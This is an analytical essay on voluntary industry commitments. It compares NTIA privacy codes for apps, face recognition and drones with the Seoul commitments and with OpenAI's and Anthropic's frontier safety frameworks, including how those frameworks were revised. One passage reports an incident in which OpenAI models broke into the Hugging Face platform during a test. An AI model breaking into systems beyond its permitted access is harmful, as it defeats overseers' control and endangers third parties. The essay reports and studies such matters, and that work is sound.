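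The advocates had reduced their demand to a single case. They wanted companies to need permission before tracking a person on a public street and identifying them by name, when the person had never heard of the company. The case for consent here is about as strong as it could be, because the person is not a customer, has not entered a shop where theft is a concern, and has not uploaded a photograph. It is hard to see where a code would require permission if it doesn't do so here.

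Nine advocates withdrew on June 16, after 16 months of talks. They came from the ACLU, CDT, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Consumer Federation of America, Common Sense Media, EFF, Consumer Action, Consumer Watchdog and Bedoya's center at Georgetown. In a joint statement that EFF published, they said industry participants could not agree on "any concrete scenario" in which companies should need a person's permission. They also said they hoped their withdrawal would lead people to reconsider whether such talks can produce effective privacy rules.

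State law gave the advocates another reason to leave. Illinois and Texas already required companies to get consent before using face recognition to identify people, and those laws covered about one American in eight (The Intercept, 2015). Bedoya feared that a code from federally convened talks might undermine those laws, according to a New York Times report that Consumer Watchdog reposted as *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*. Staying could therefore have left the advocates with a code worse than none, whereas even a weak code was an improvement in the app talks. Bedoya advised anyone who wanted better privacy laws to go to their state capital and stay away from Washington.

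Consumer Watchdog wrote in *Privacy Advocates Quit Commerce Department Facial Recognition Talks* that the talks failed because, without a baseline privacy law, companies had no incentive to develop a code with meaningful protections. Consumer Watchdog took part in the talks and made this argument a year before Kaminski published a fuller version, so the explanation was not invented long afterwards. But the group had wanted legislation from the start and would probably have blamed the lack of it for any disappointment.

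NTIA said that it was disappointed, that the talks had made good progress, and that it would continue with whoever wanted to attend. Szabo thought the remaining participants could still agree on transparency, notice, data security and some control over sharing. He said in NetChoice's *Facial recognition talks in turmoil as privacy groups bail* that asking companies to get consent in advance each time would be onerous. That is a fair objection to a broad opt-in rule, since a photo app might have to ask everyone in the background of a holiday picture. But it doesn't explain why the industry side also refused an opt-in rule for the case of the stranger on the street.

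Some companies would apparently have accepted stricter terms than the industry side did. *Push for facial recognition privacy standards hits roadblock* (Flaherty, 2015) reported that Microsoft, which took part in the talks, said it supported requiring people's consent before software recognizes them. Brian Brackeen, the founder of the face recognition company Kairos, went further. In *Our View on Facial Recognition Privacy Talks Breaking Down*, he endorsed the advocates' position on face recognition in public streets and had no objection to opt-in consent in most commercial settings. But he thought the walkout was a mistake, because fixed bottom lines prevent compromise and the code would now lack the checks the advocates had provided.

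Microsoft and Kairos risked little by making these statements, since neither company had to act on them. Even so, the statements make it hard to treat the walkout as proof that the whole industry rejected consent. When a group works by consensus, its least willing members can limit the agreement to what they will accept. The advocates did not publicly say which companies or trade groups had refused.

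The talks continued for another year, with only three more meetings, in July 2015, March 2016 and June 2016. There were two drafts at the July 2015 meeting, one with almost the same title as the biometrics association's paper from the previous summer. The final document, *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, kept most of that title. This suggests that the industry's text was the starting point, though a title is weak evidence of where the clauses came from.

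Participants finished the face recognition code on June 15, 2016. NetChoice, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and other trade groups welcomed it. According to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, an NTIA spokeswoman thanked those who had stayed and repeated that such talks are strongest when all interested parties take part. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), several of the groups that had left said the text vindicated their decision because it did not ask companies to get consent before collecting face images and using them for recognition.

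The advocates probably didn't weaken the code on consent by leaving, because the industry side had already refused their position on it. They may have weakened it on deletion. In December 2014 the whole group had been discussing how people could withdraw their templates from a database, but the federation says the final text does not encourage companies to let people delete them. We can't know whether the advocates would have won that point by staying, or whether the companies would have refused it as well and then advertised a code with nine consumer advocates' names on it.

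### Drones

The drone talks had already begun to take shape when the advocates walked out. NTIA had asked for public comments in March 2015, soon after the presidential memorandum, and the first meeting took place on August 3, seven weeks after the walkout. The Center for Digital Democracy wanted no part of it. It told NTIA that its earlier efforts had accomplished nothing significant and that it had a "major conflict of interest" on privacy, as Next TV's *CDD Tells NTIA to Bow Out of Drone Privacy* reported. (Its parent, the Commerce Department, exists largely to promote business.)

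CDT, by contrast, wrote a draft. The meeting papers in NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process* include its template from September and a fuller text from October. The law firm Hogan Lovells marked up the October text and produced a competing version in November. NetChoice also had a draft. By late December there was a combined draft, which a subgroup of companies, trade groups and advocates kept revising until the spring. Jules Polonetsky, who ran the Future of Privacy Forum and belonged to the subgroup, spoke of "careful negotiation and compromise" in the forum's *Progress on Drone Privacy Best Practices*.

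The drone talks ended on May 18, 2016, at the sixth meeting. Counting the public comments, the process took 13 months and involved dozens of parties, according to *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process; Releases Consensus Document on Voluntary Best Practices*. NTIA's list of 21 supporters includes Amazon, Google's research company X, Intel, the US Chamber of Commerce, several drone associations, CDT and New America's Open Technology Institute. NTIA credited the agreement to "a diverse group of stakeholders", but when the face recognition talks ended a month later without the consumer groups, it credited that agreement to "a group of stakeholders".

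The list of supporters is less impressive than it looks, because at least four of the 21 represent news organizations and the text exempts newsgathering. Their lawyer had asked for this exemption, and there is a serious free-press argument for it. But it meant that these groups supported rules for others without accepting any constraint themselves.

Access Now (a digital rights group), the ACLU and EFF refused to support the document. In the ACLU's *Letter from Privacy Groups to Participants in the NTIA Multi-Stakeholder Process*, they asked for fifteen changes to the April draft. One would have required express consent for continuous surveillance of a person, which the draft allowed if operators had a "compelling need". The other participants rejected the changes, according to ACLU analyst Jay Stanley in *Industry-Dominated Group Writes Drone Privacy “Best Practices” That Don’t Deserve the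 Name* (2016). Stanley had heard that Amazon led the negotiations for the industry, and he asked why it would not promise to avoid continuous surveillance unless it was planning to do some.

Some manufacturers also refused, for the opposite reason. *Privacy fears* (Koenig, 2016) reported that four companies, including the drone maker DJI and the camera maker GoPro, would not sign. Their spokeswoman said that no such guidelines existed for security cameras or for people who take photographs from ladders, and that drone users shouldn't face tougher rules. The text was therefore strict enough to deter companies whose customers already flew drones with cameras. Amazon and X had more to gain from an agreement because they wanted to deliver parcels by drone and needed the public to tolerate it.

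### Why some advocates stayed

Four groups took a position on all three subjects.

| Group | Apps, 2013 | Face recognition, 2015 | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Supported | Left | Supported |
| ACLU | Supported | Left | Objected to the text |
| EFF | Supported | Left | Objected to the text |
| Center for Digital Democracy | Abstained | Left | Asked NTIA to step aside |

CDT is the most informative of the four because it left one set of talks and, within a year, supported the result of another. The agency and the rules were the same, and there was still no federal privacy statute, so something about the subject or the offer must have made the difference.

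Chris Calabrese, by then CDT's vice president of policy, told Koenig that the drone guidelines had all the important protections the group had sought, including one against persistent surveillance in public places. Calabrese had negotiated the app code for the ACLU three years earlier. CDT, and possibly Calabrese himself, had helped write the drone guidelines, so he had reason to describe them favorably to a reporter.

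The drone companies may also have had less to give up. About 5,600 drones were registered for commercial use in May 2016, and drone delivery was still mostly a plan. A company that never intended to follow people with delivery drones would lose little by promising not to. Facebook, by contrast, had long used face recognition on its site, and a consent rule could have interfered with a product that already had users. In the earlier inequality, *c* was probably lower for drones.

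The threat of law may also have been greater for drones. The drone meeting papers include several surveys of state drone laws and pending bills, and some businesses hoped that voluntary guidelines would head off tougher regulation. But the face recognition companies faced two existing state laws, with consent requirements stricter than anything in the drone text, and they did not concede. State law is therefore at most part of the explanation.

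The form of the dispute also mattered. By June 2015, consent to face recognition had become a yes-or-no question, and the answer was no. With drones, the drafters wrote a prohibition and then qualified it, which Stanley told Koenig was "weasel language." CDT could therefore point to the prohibition and the ACLU to the qualification, and both were reading the clause correctly.

Oddly, the ACLU and EFF supported a slight code on app notices but rejected a drone text that covered much more. Their letter suggests that they objected largely to the label. Companies would be able to advertise that they followed "best practices" with the backing of privacy advocates, and the three groups thought companies should have to make certain basic commitments to earn this. A list of best practices comes close to certifying that the practices are acceptable, which a code that only describes an app's data collection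 does not do. As for the contents, Stanley wrote that drone companies should certainly follow the document, as a bare minimum, and Access Now's *These aren't the drone standards you're looking for* called them "kind of okay practices".

The prediction about advocates leaving needs correcting, because they will often accept a text that achieves little, provided it doesn't approve of what they oppose or get in the way of a better law. Although a walkout is a sign that a negotiation has gone badly, the lack of one is weak evidence that companies have agreed to anything burdensome.

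### Who could walk out of an AI commitment?

The negotiations over the AI commitments left no comparable public record. The Biden administration settled the text of the 2023 commitments privately with the companies. That summer it also consulted AI researchers and labor, consumer and civil rights groups, but about AI in general. It published no series of drafts, so outsiders can't see whether an early version would have required more of the companies or which company objected.

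When the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments in Seoul, sixteen companies had already signed on. Unlike consumer groups, governments can threaten to legislate, which gives them one advantage in negotiating with companies. But these governments also wanted a successful summit, which gave them a reason to accept whatever wording the companies would sign. Under the Seoul text, companies are to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public help to assess the companies' risks and frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that none of them do.

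An AI company that writes its own safety framework can make it stricter than its rivals' without needing them to agree. Microsoft said it favored prior consent for face recognition, but its group in the privacy talks could not agree on it. The disadvantage of writing a framework alone is that the company doesn't need its critics' approval either, so they gain no influence by withholding it.

The company's employees are best placed to object, and they can have a great deal of power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. No consumer group at NTIA ever had that much leverage. But the employees used it to restore an executive, which does not show that they would do the same over a broken safety promise. Many of them also stood to lose money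 if the company fell apart, so they had a financial reason to act as well as loyalty.

The closest parallel to the 2015 walkout came six months later. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, and the company had publicly promised that work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Like the nine advocates, he gave his reasons publicly and named something specific he hadn't been able to get. OpenAI disbanded the team and, four days after his post, signed the Seoul commitments.

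Leike soon joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A resignation like this can hurt a company more than losing an advocate's signature, because a rival gains the researcher. It may also leave the company less careful, because an employee who leaves over safety can no longer argue for it from inside. The advocates who left NTIA's talks had been outnumbered anyway.

Departing staff are not always free to explain why they left, either. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It released former employees from these terms in May 2024, after press reports about them. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether someone who left quietly was satisfied, indifferent or protecting their equity. The privacy advocates faced no such penalty, and published their joint statement on the day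 they left.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. They wanted to be able to tell people if safeguards were poor, but didn't ask for any particular test or safeguard. Participants in an open negotiation can voice such criticism from the first day.

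We can learn less from outsiders' letters, because signing one takes almost no effort or commitment. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tens of thousands of people signed. None of the leading companies announced a pause in response, and the White House commitments four months later did not include one. We can infer that many people wanted a pause and that the companies didn't agree to it. We can't tell from the public sequence of events whether the letter made the companies more willing to sign something milder.

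Resignations are better evidence than signatures, since the person who resigns gives up a salary and often a say in the work. But they can be hard to interpret, because researchers also leave AI companies for more money, to found their own, or because they are tired. A resignation is the strongest evidence when the person names the promise that the company failed to keep. Even then, the company can hire replacements who agree with it, which NTIA could not do when the consumer groups left. If resignations later stop, the company may have started keeping its promises, or the people who would have resigned may already have gone.

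## The texts: what the documents oblige anyone to do

A commitment can constrain a company only if somebody could show that the company had broken it. A developer that adopted the app code could breach it by leaving one word off a screen, but it is hard to think of anything that would clearly breach most of the face recognition practices.

### Apps: one notice, sixteen entries

In July 2013, participants voted on NTIA's *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013), which mainly uses "shall" to set out its requirements. A developer who adopts the code must show users a short notice stating which of eight kinds of data the app collects and which of eight kinds of recipient receive that data.

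| Data | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Ad networks |
| Browser history | Carriers |
| Phone or text log | Consumer data resellers |
| Contacts | Data analytics providers |
| Financial information | Government entities |
| Health, medical or therapy information | Operating systems and platforms |
| Location | Other apps |
| User files | Social networks |

The code does not limit what an app may collect. A developer could collect all eight kinds of data, pass them to all eight kinds of recipient, and comply by listing them. The notice does not have to appear before someone installs the app, and the developer has to link to a full privacy policy only "if any exists".

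Still, a researcher could catch a developer whose notice leaves something out. Suppose a flashlight app copies the user's address book to the developer's server, and the developer sells it to a data broker. The notice must then list both "Contacts" and "Consumer Data Resellers". If "Contacts" is missing, a researcher can show this by recording what leaves the phone and comparing it with the notice. A missing "Consumer Data Resellers" is harder to prove, because the researcher can't see what the developer sends to the broker.

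The exemptions make both cases harder. Developers can leave out data that they promptly strip of identifying details, and data that they give to a contractor who may use it only to serve the app and may not pass it on. They can also leave out any collection or sharing that is necessary for one of seven operational purposes, including protecting the app's security, limiting how often a user sees an advertisement, and working to "maintain, improve or analyze the functioning of the app". Almost any data about users might help a developer improve an app. The word "necessary" narrows the exemption, but the drafters didn't name anyone to decide what is necessary.

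Developers are also exempt for data collection they don't know about. If an advertising library inside an app takes the address book without the developer's permission or knowledge, the developer is not in breach until it finds out, as long as it didn't deliberately avoid finding out. This is fair to a small developer who installed the library in good faith, but it means that a researcher who catches the data leaving the phone may still have to prove what the developer knew.

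Each exemption is defensible on its own. If developers had to list every routine transfer, most notices would show most entries, and users would learn to ignore them. But together the exemptions give a developer several possible answers to any accusation, and the evidence for those answers is mostly in its own contracts and on its own servers.

In the code itself, the drafters advised developers to check carefully that they could meet the requirements before committing to them, "because commitment may create legal responsibilities". The advice was honest, but it was also the disincentive that Rubinstein and Hirsch had predicted a year earlier.

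### Face recognition: "encouraged to"

By June 2016 the participants in the face recognition talks had settled on a much softer verb, "encouraged", which appears nine times in NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*. The document encourages companies to publish a policy on face templates, put up a notice where cameras recognize people, take reasonable steps to keep the data sound, and give people a way to get in touch. It is firmer only on data security, where companies "should" run a program of reasonable safeguards.

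A company that adopts these practices and then puts up no notice has arguably broken no promise, because one can be encouraged to do something and not do it. (The FTC considers the overall impression that a claim leaves on consumers, so a company that boasted of following the practices while ignoring all of them might still get into trouble.)

The participants encouraged companies to consider several factors before deploying face recognition. The first, "voluntary or involuntary enrollment", concerns consent, the issue over which the consumer groups had left a year earlier. A company could consider this factor, decide to enroll every passer-by without asking, and still have followed the recommendation.

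Under one clause, companies that use face recognition to identify people "are encouraged to" let those people control the sharing of their templates with an unaffiliated third party that doesn't already have the templates. But the definition of an unaffiliated third party excludes anyone who uses the company's products or services. If a face recognition firm sells its service to a chain of shops, the shops are its users, so the clause arguably doesn't cover what the firm shares with them.

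The scope is also narrow. The practices do not apply to "security applications", which the drafters defined to include preventing shoplifting and fraud. Many shops install face recognition mainly for this purpose, and it was the use at issue in the FTC's later case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The document also excludes governments and systems that only count visitors or estimate their ages.

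NTIA posted a discussion draft dated May 1, 2016, six weeks before the last meeting. The final text differs from it only in punctuation and in one footnote, where "create" became "creates". The remaining participants had evidently finished negotiating by the end of April.

Both versions contain what look like leftovers from other documents. According to a footnote, companies should take account of "personal wellness data" when they remove identifying details, although the subject is faces. The security clause refers to "the operator's size and complexity". The document never defines "operator", but the word fits someone flying a drone, and the drone practices contain almost the same sentence. In the face recognition text, a stray quotation mark follows the sentence, as if someone had pasted it in. These slips matter little in themselves, but they suggest that nobody read the text as closely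 as they would if they expected to be held to it.

Under the clause on correcting and deleting data, a company's policy should describe how people can review, correct or delete their templates if the company offers this. A company that refuses deletion requests can therefore leave the subject out. If the participants had asked companies to publish *whether* they accept such requests, that company would have had to admit its refusal, and a journalist could have compiled a list of the companies that refuse.

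The face recognition code has a heading called "Data Quality", a term that in privacy principles usually means data should be accurate. Under it, the code encourages companies to maintain the "integrity" of templates, which a footnote defines as an assurance that the company that created them is trusted. A shop whose system keeps mistaking one customer for another would not obviously fall short of this standard.

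### Drones: firm duties with exits

The drone practices contain more actual duties. NTIA's *Voluntary Best Practices for UAS Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems) mostly uses "should" and qualifies nearly every duty.

| What operators should do | Qualifier |
|---|---|
| Tell people in advance when and where a drone may record them | "Where practicable", and only a "reasonable effort" |
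| Avoid recording people who can reasonably expect privacy | Unless they consent or there is a "compelling need"; covers only intentional recording by an operator who knows of the expectation |
| Avoid continuous surveillance of individuals | Unless they consent or there is a "compelling need" |
| Limit flights over private property without consent | Only where this won't impede the purpose of the flight |
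| Not keep data longer than reasonably necessary | "Reasonable effort" to avoid doing so knowingly |
| Not use or share data for marketing without consent | "Reasonable effort" |
| Not use data to decide on jobs, credit or health care without consent | An exception where the rules for a particular sector allow it |

The duties cover only data that identifies a particular person. If an operator films a crowd and is unlikely to link anyone in it to a name, most of the table doesn't apply. A person's conduct can also imply consent.

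The last row comes closest to a flat ban in any of the three privacy documents. If an employer used drone footage without consent to turn down an applicant, anyone who learned of it could name the clause the employer broke. The face recognition participants dealt with the same uses a month later, but they made a template's possible effect on someone's job, credit, housing or health care only another factor to consider. Few companies were planning to screen job applicants by drone, but screening people by their faces was a plausible business. This fits the theory that companies most readily give up practices they weren't going to adopt anyway.

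Qualifiers can be legitimate, since a hobbyist with one drone can't do what Amazon can. The Future of Privacy Forum (2016) explained the words "reasonable" and "practical" as flexibility for smaller operators and for cases where compliance would be impractical. American law often uses the word "reasonable", and judges and juries decide what it means case by case. But the drone drafters tried to keep the courts out by writing that the practices do not create "a legal standard of care", which a court uses to decide whether someone was negligent. This leaves the meaning of "reasonable" mostly to the operator.

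The drone best practices also state that they should not serve as a template for future laws, partly because mandatory rules could conflict with the First Amendment. The constitutional question is real, since taking pictures in public can be protected speech. But the disclaimer also suited any company that hoped the document would make a statute less likely.

People tend to drop qualifiers when they summarize a text. A law firm's notice on the Hunton Privacy Blog lists "avoid sharing personal information for marketing" as one of the practices, but omits the "reasonable effort" qualifier and the exception for consent. A customer who heard that a company followed the practices would probably have understood them in this stricter form.

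### The Seoul promise

The companies that signed in Seoul in 2024 promised more on paper than anyone did at NTIA. Under the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, each company has to explain how it chose its risk thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. Its promise not to develop or deploy a model applies "in the extreme", if no safeguards can bring the model's risk below the thresholds.

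The easiest breach to prove is failing to publish a framework by the deadline, because anyone can check whether the document exists. The text allows companies' approaches to "evolve", but changing them without giving public reasons is also a breach.

A breach of the central promise is much harder to prove. A company may go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so an outsider would need evidence that the company itself had judged the risk too high and proceeded anyway. If the company had judged the risk acceptable on weak evidence, the outsider could complain only that the assessment was poor. The governments foresaw part of this problem and added that it "should be possible to assess" whether a company has crossed its thresholds, but they didn't give anyone the job of assessing it.

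The text has no exception for competition, so a signatory's promise still holds even if another company has already released a more dangerous model. The companies' own frameworks have moved away from the text on this point.

### What the frameworks add

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) show how two leading companies turned these general promises into procedures.

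| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Two levels for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, one for automated research |
| Promised action | At High, no deployment without sufficient safeguards. At Critical, no further development until it has specified safeguards | Keep certain protections and publish regular risk reports. Delay models in two situations that depend on rivals |
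| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Rivals | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Makes no promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone |
| Revision | Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes a list of them |

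(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that elects members of Anthropic's board and whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company.)

The thresholds are much more detailed than anything in the privacy documents. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if, for example, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. It counts a model as High for biology if the model gives real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat.

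Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. In the policy's example of doubling, more computing power and better algorithms together make training nine times as effective in a normal year. Fitting two such years into one would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), so a company that went from a factor of nine to a factor of 18 would be far short of the threshold.

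A detailed threshold can still be hard to apply. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace gives less reason to expect. This is coherent, but the change means that AI could do a large share of a company's research without crossing that part of the threshold. The definition matters because crossing the threshold triggers Anthropic's promises about delay.

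METR's December 2025 comparison shows that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks of the same general type. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend). Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. But Meta's thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This makes the promise depend less obviously on rivals, since a model that offers the same dangerous help as one already on the market might not uniquely enable anything.

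xAI used more numerical benchmarks than most, which should make a breach easier to identify. But it described them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and a company can't breach a promise that it may do something. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's had the first but not the second. These counts show which frameworks address the subject, not how firmly. They are also from before Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026.

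### How Anthropic took out the pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures.

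Anthropic kept this commitment through its next three revisions but loosened some of the details around it. In October 2024 it extended the time allowed between full evaluations from three months to six. It said the old schedule had led to rushed tests and disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its third-level security to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied third-level protections.

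Anthropic loosened the requirement in May, a week before having to meet it, which fits the prediction that companies loosen promises when they begin to bind. Anthropic explained that insider theft wasn't central to the dangers at that level, which were more likely to come from many users getting past a public model's safeguards. That may well be right, but given the timing, the company can't expect outsiders to take it entirely on trust.

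The larger change came in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It put the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk low in the second group and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still recommends that developers of very capable models make a strong argument that the models are safe, but it no longer promises to stop if it can't make that argument itself.

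Anthropic called this a response to a collective action problem, a situation in which any party that acts well alone ends up worse off. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

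As in the earlier example of two labs, a lab has little reason to promise to delay on its own, and one that had promised would want to get out of it. Anthropic's critics and defenders can therefore agree on much of this explanation. They disagree about whether the company should have kept its promise anyway.

Anthropic made some promises to delay that depend on what its rivals do. They apply to models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

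- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

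Neither case covers the situation in which a careless competitor is close behind or ahead. Anthropic does not promise to delay then, though it reserves the right to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. Most people who worry about an AI race have this situation in mind.

Conditional promises could help the two labs in the example hold back together when neither would start alone. But each lab judges for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either case applies.

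Anthropic replaced the old pause with procedural duties that an outsider can check more easily. It has to publish a risk report every three to six months, so anyone could see a breach if eight months passed without one. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the trust must both approve the report, and it must set out what it knows about those rivals. It also has to commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy's procedures about once a year. These duties are useful, but a company could fulfill them all and still release a model that it would have had to hold back under the 2023 policy.

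Later revisions have strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams build weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new threshold is harder to meet in one respect, because a model must substitute for scarce human experts, but easier in another, because the weapons need only be as damaging as COVID-19. In July the company limited the fully unredacted risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read, to a group of at least 200 employees. Leaks are a reasonable worry for a growing company, but fewer employees can now spot a problem that the public version leaves out.

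### The dispute over the change

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had promised. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the rewrite of the policy as a broken commitment, and that some concluded that such commitments are worth nothing. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and followed its own procedure for changing it. Both sides can be right, because the company had the right to revise the policy, but a promise to stop under pressure gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it once the pressure arrives.

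Anthropic wrote that the situation in which it would have to pause alone "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". So the company wasn't yet facing a pause, but it could expect to approach the next thresholds. The sequence supports the prediction about loosening, including the part about companies citing competitors, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have had to stop within months.

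The reason Anthropic gave would also have supported the narrower change of keeping the pause and adding an exception for when a careless rival is already ahead. Instead, Anthropic removed the general commitment and promised delay only in the two listed cases. One defense is that a company shouldn't be negotiating exceptions in the middle of a race. But an exception would have required Anthropic to show that a rival was careless before proceeding, whereas now it promises to wait only if it finds good evidence that its rivals are behind or careful.

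The Wall Street Journal reported the change under the headline "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and PC Gamer called the pause the company's "defining safety promise". thezvi thought the Journal's emphasis on competitive pressure oversimplified the situation and left a lot out, but did not seem wrong.

The bad headlines about the February change suggest that withdrawing a public promise can hurt a company, though they don't establish whether the change was wrong. They may also discourage other companies from making such promises. If the lab that made an unusually explicit promise gets the most criticism for retracting it, a cautious lawyer elsewhere has reason to advise promising less in the first place.

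### OpenAI's rival clause

OpenAI had addressed the same problem ten months earlier with an exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

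These conditions give outsiders something to check. If OpenAI quietly weakened its safeguards after a rival's release, it would breach the duty to announce the change. But the minimum level of safeguards depends on the least careful rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI scored 8 and that rival 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective, as long as it judged that the overall risk hadn't risen meaningfully. That judgment is easier to make once the rival has already raised the risk for everyone.

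Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, when it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This contrast matches the wording of the limits but makes the change look larger than it was, because the old ceiling applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new High level describes what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, so a model with dangerous abilities and good safeguards could have passed under either version.

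The vague phrase "sufficiently minimize" is a better target for criticism. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as strengthening the requirements on this point. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog ailabwatch said the new version was clearer and took misaligned models more seriously. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work. The same criticism applies to most of these documents. Two companies could promise sufficient safeguards, with one accepting a 1% chance of failure and the other 20%, and neither would be in breach.

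For Critical models, OpenAI made a stricter-looking promise to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it can end the halt by finishing the specification. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its strengthened security requirements and let the rest continue.

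On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large training run until August 28. These were real sacrifices, but they can't all be credited to the framework, because OpenAI tied the two-week pause to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

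OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, when Astra was already under suspicion. A rule for an extreme case is easiest to write while the case is far away, but at that point nobody knows enough to fill in the details. By the time the details become clear, the company has a nearly finished product that depends on them.

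Companies are moving some of this material into separate documents in response to new legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements outside its main policy. Readers now have to compare the two sets of documents to distinguish what a company must do from what it currently intends to do.

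### More specific, but harder to check

On the whole, the AI frameworks are more specific than the privacy documents. Anthropic's policy names an official to answer for compliance, sets a schedule for reports and gives employees a channel for reporting breaches. The privacy documents do none of this. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks also identify a point at which the company must stop offering a product, which no privacy document does. The face recognition participants called detailed practices "not feasible or practical" because the technology had so many uses. Frontier AI has at least as many uses, yet the companies wrote detailed thresholds for it.

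But a detailed promise can still be hard to check. The app code, despite its exemptions, is easier to check than a promise about AI capabilities because it covers what happens on the user's own phone. An evaluator testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon needs access to the model without its usual safeguards, experts who can judge its answers, and a company willing to grant that access and listen to the experts. Checking whether a model has doubled the speed of a company's research would also require the company's internal records.

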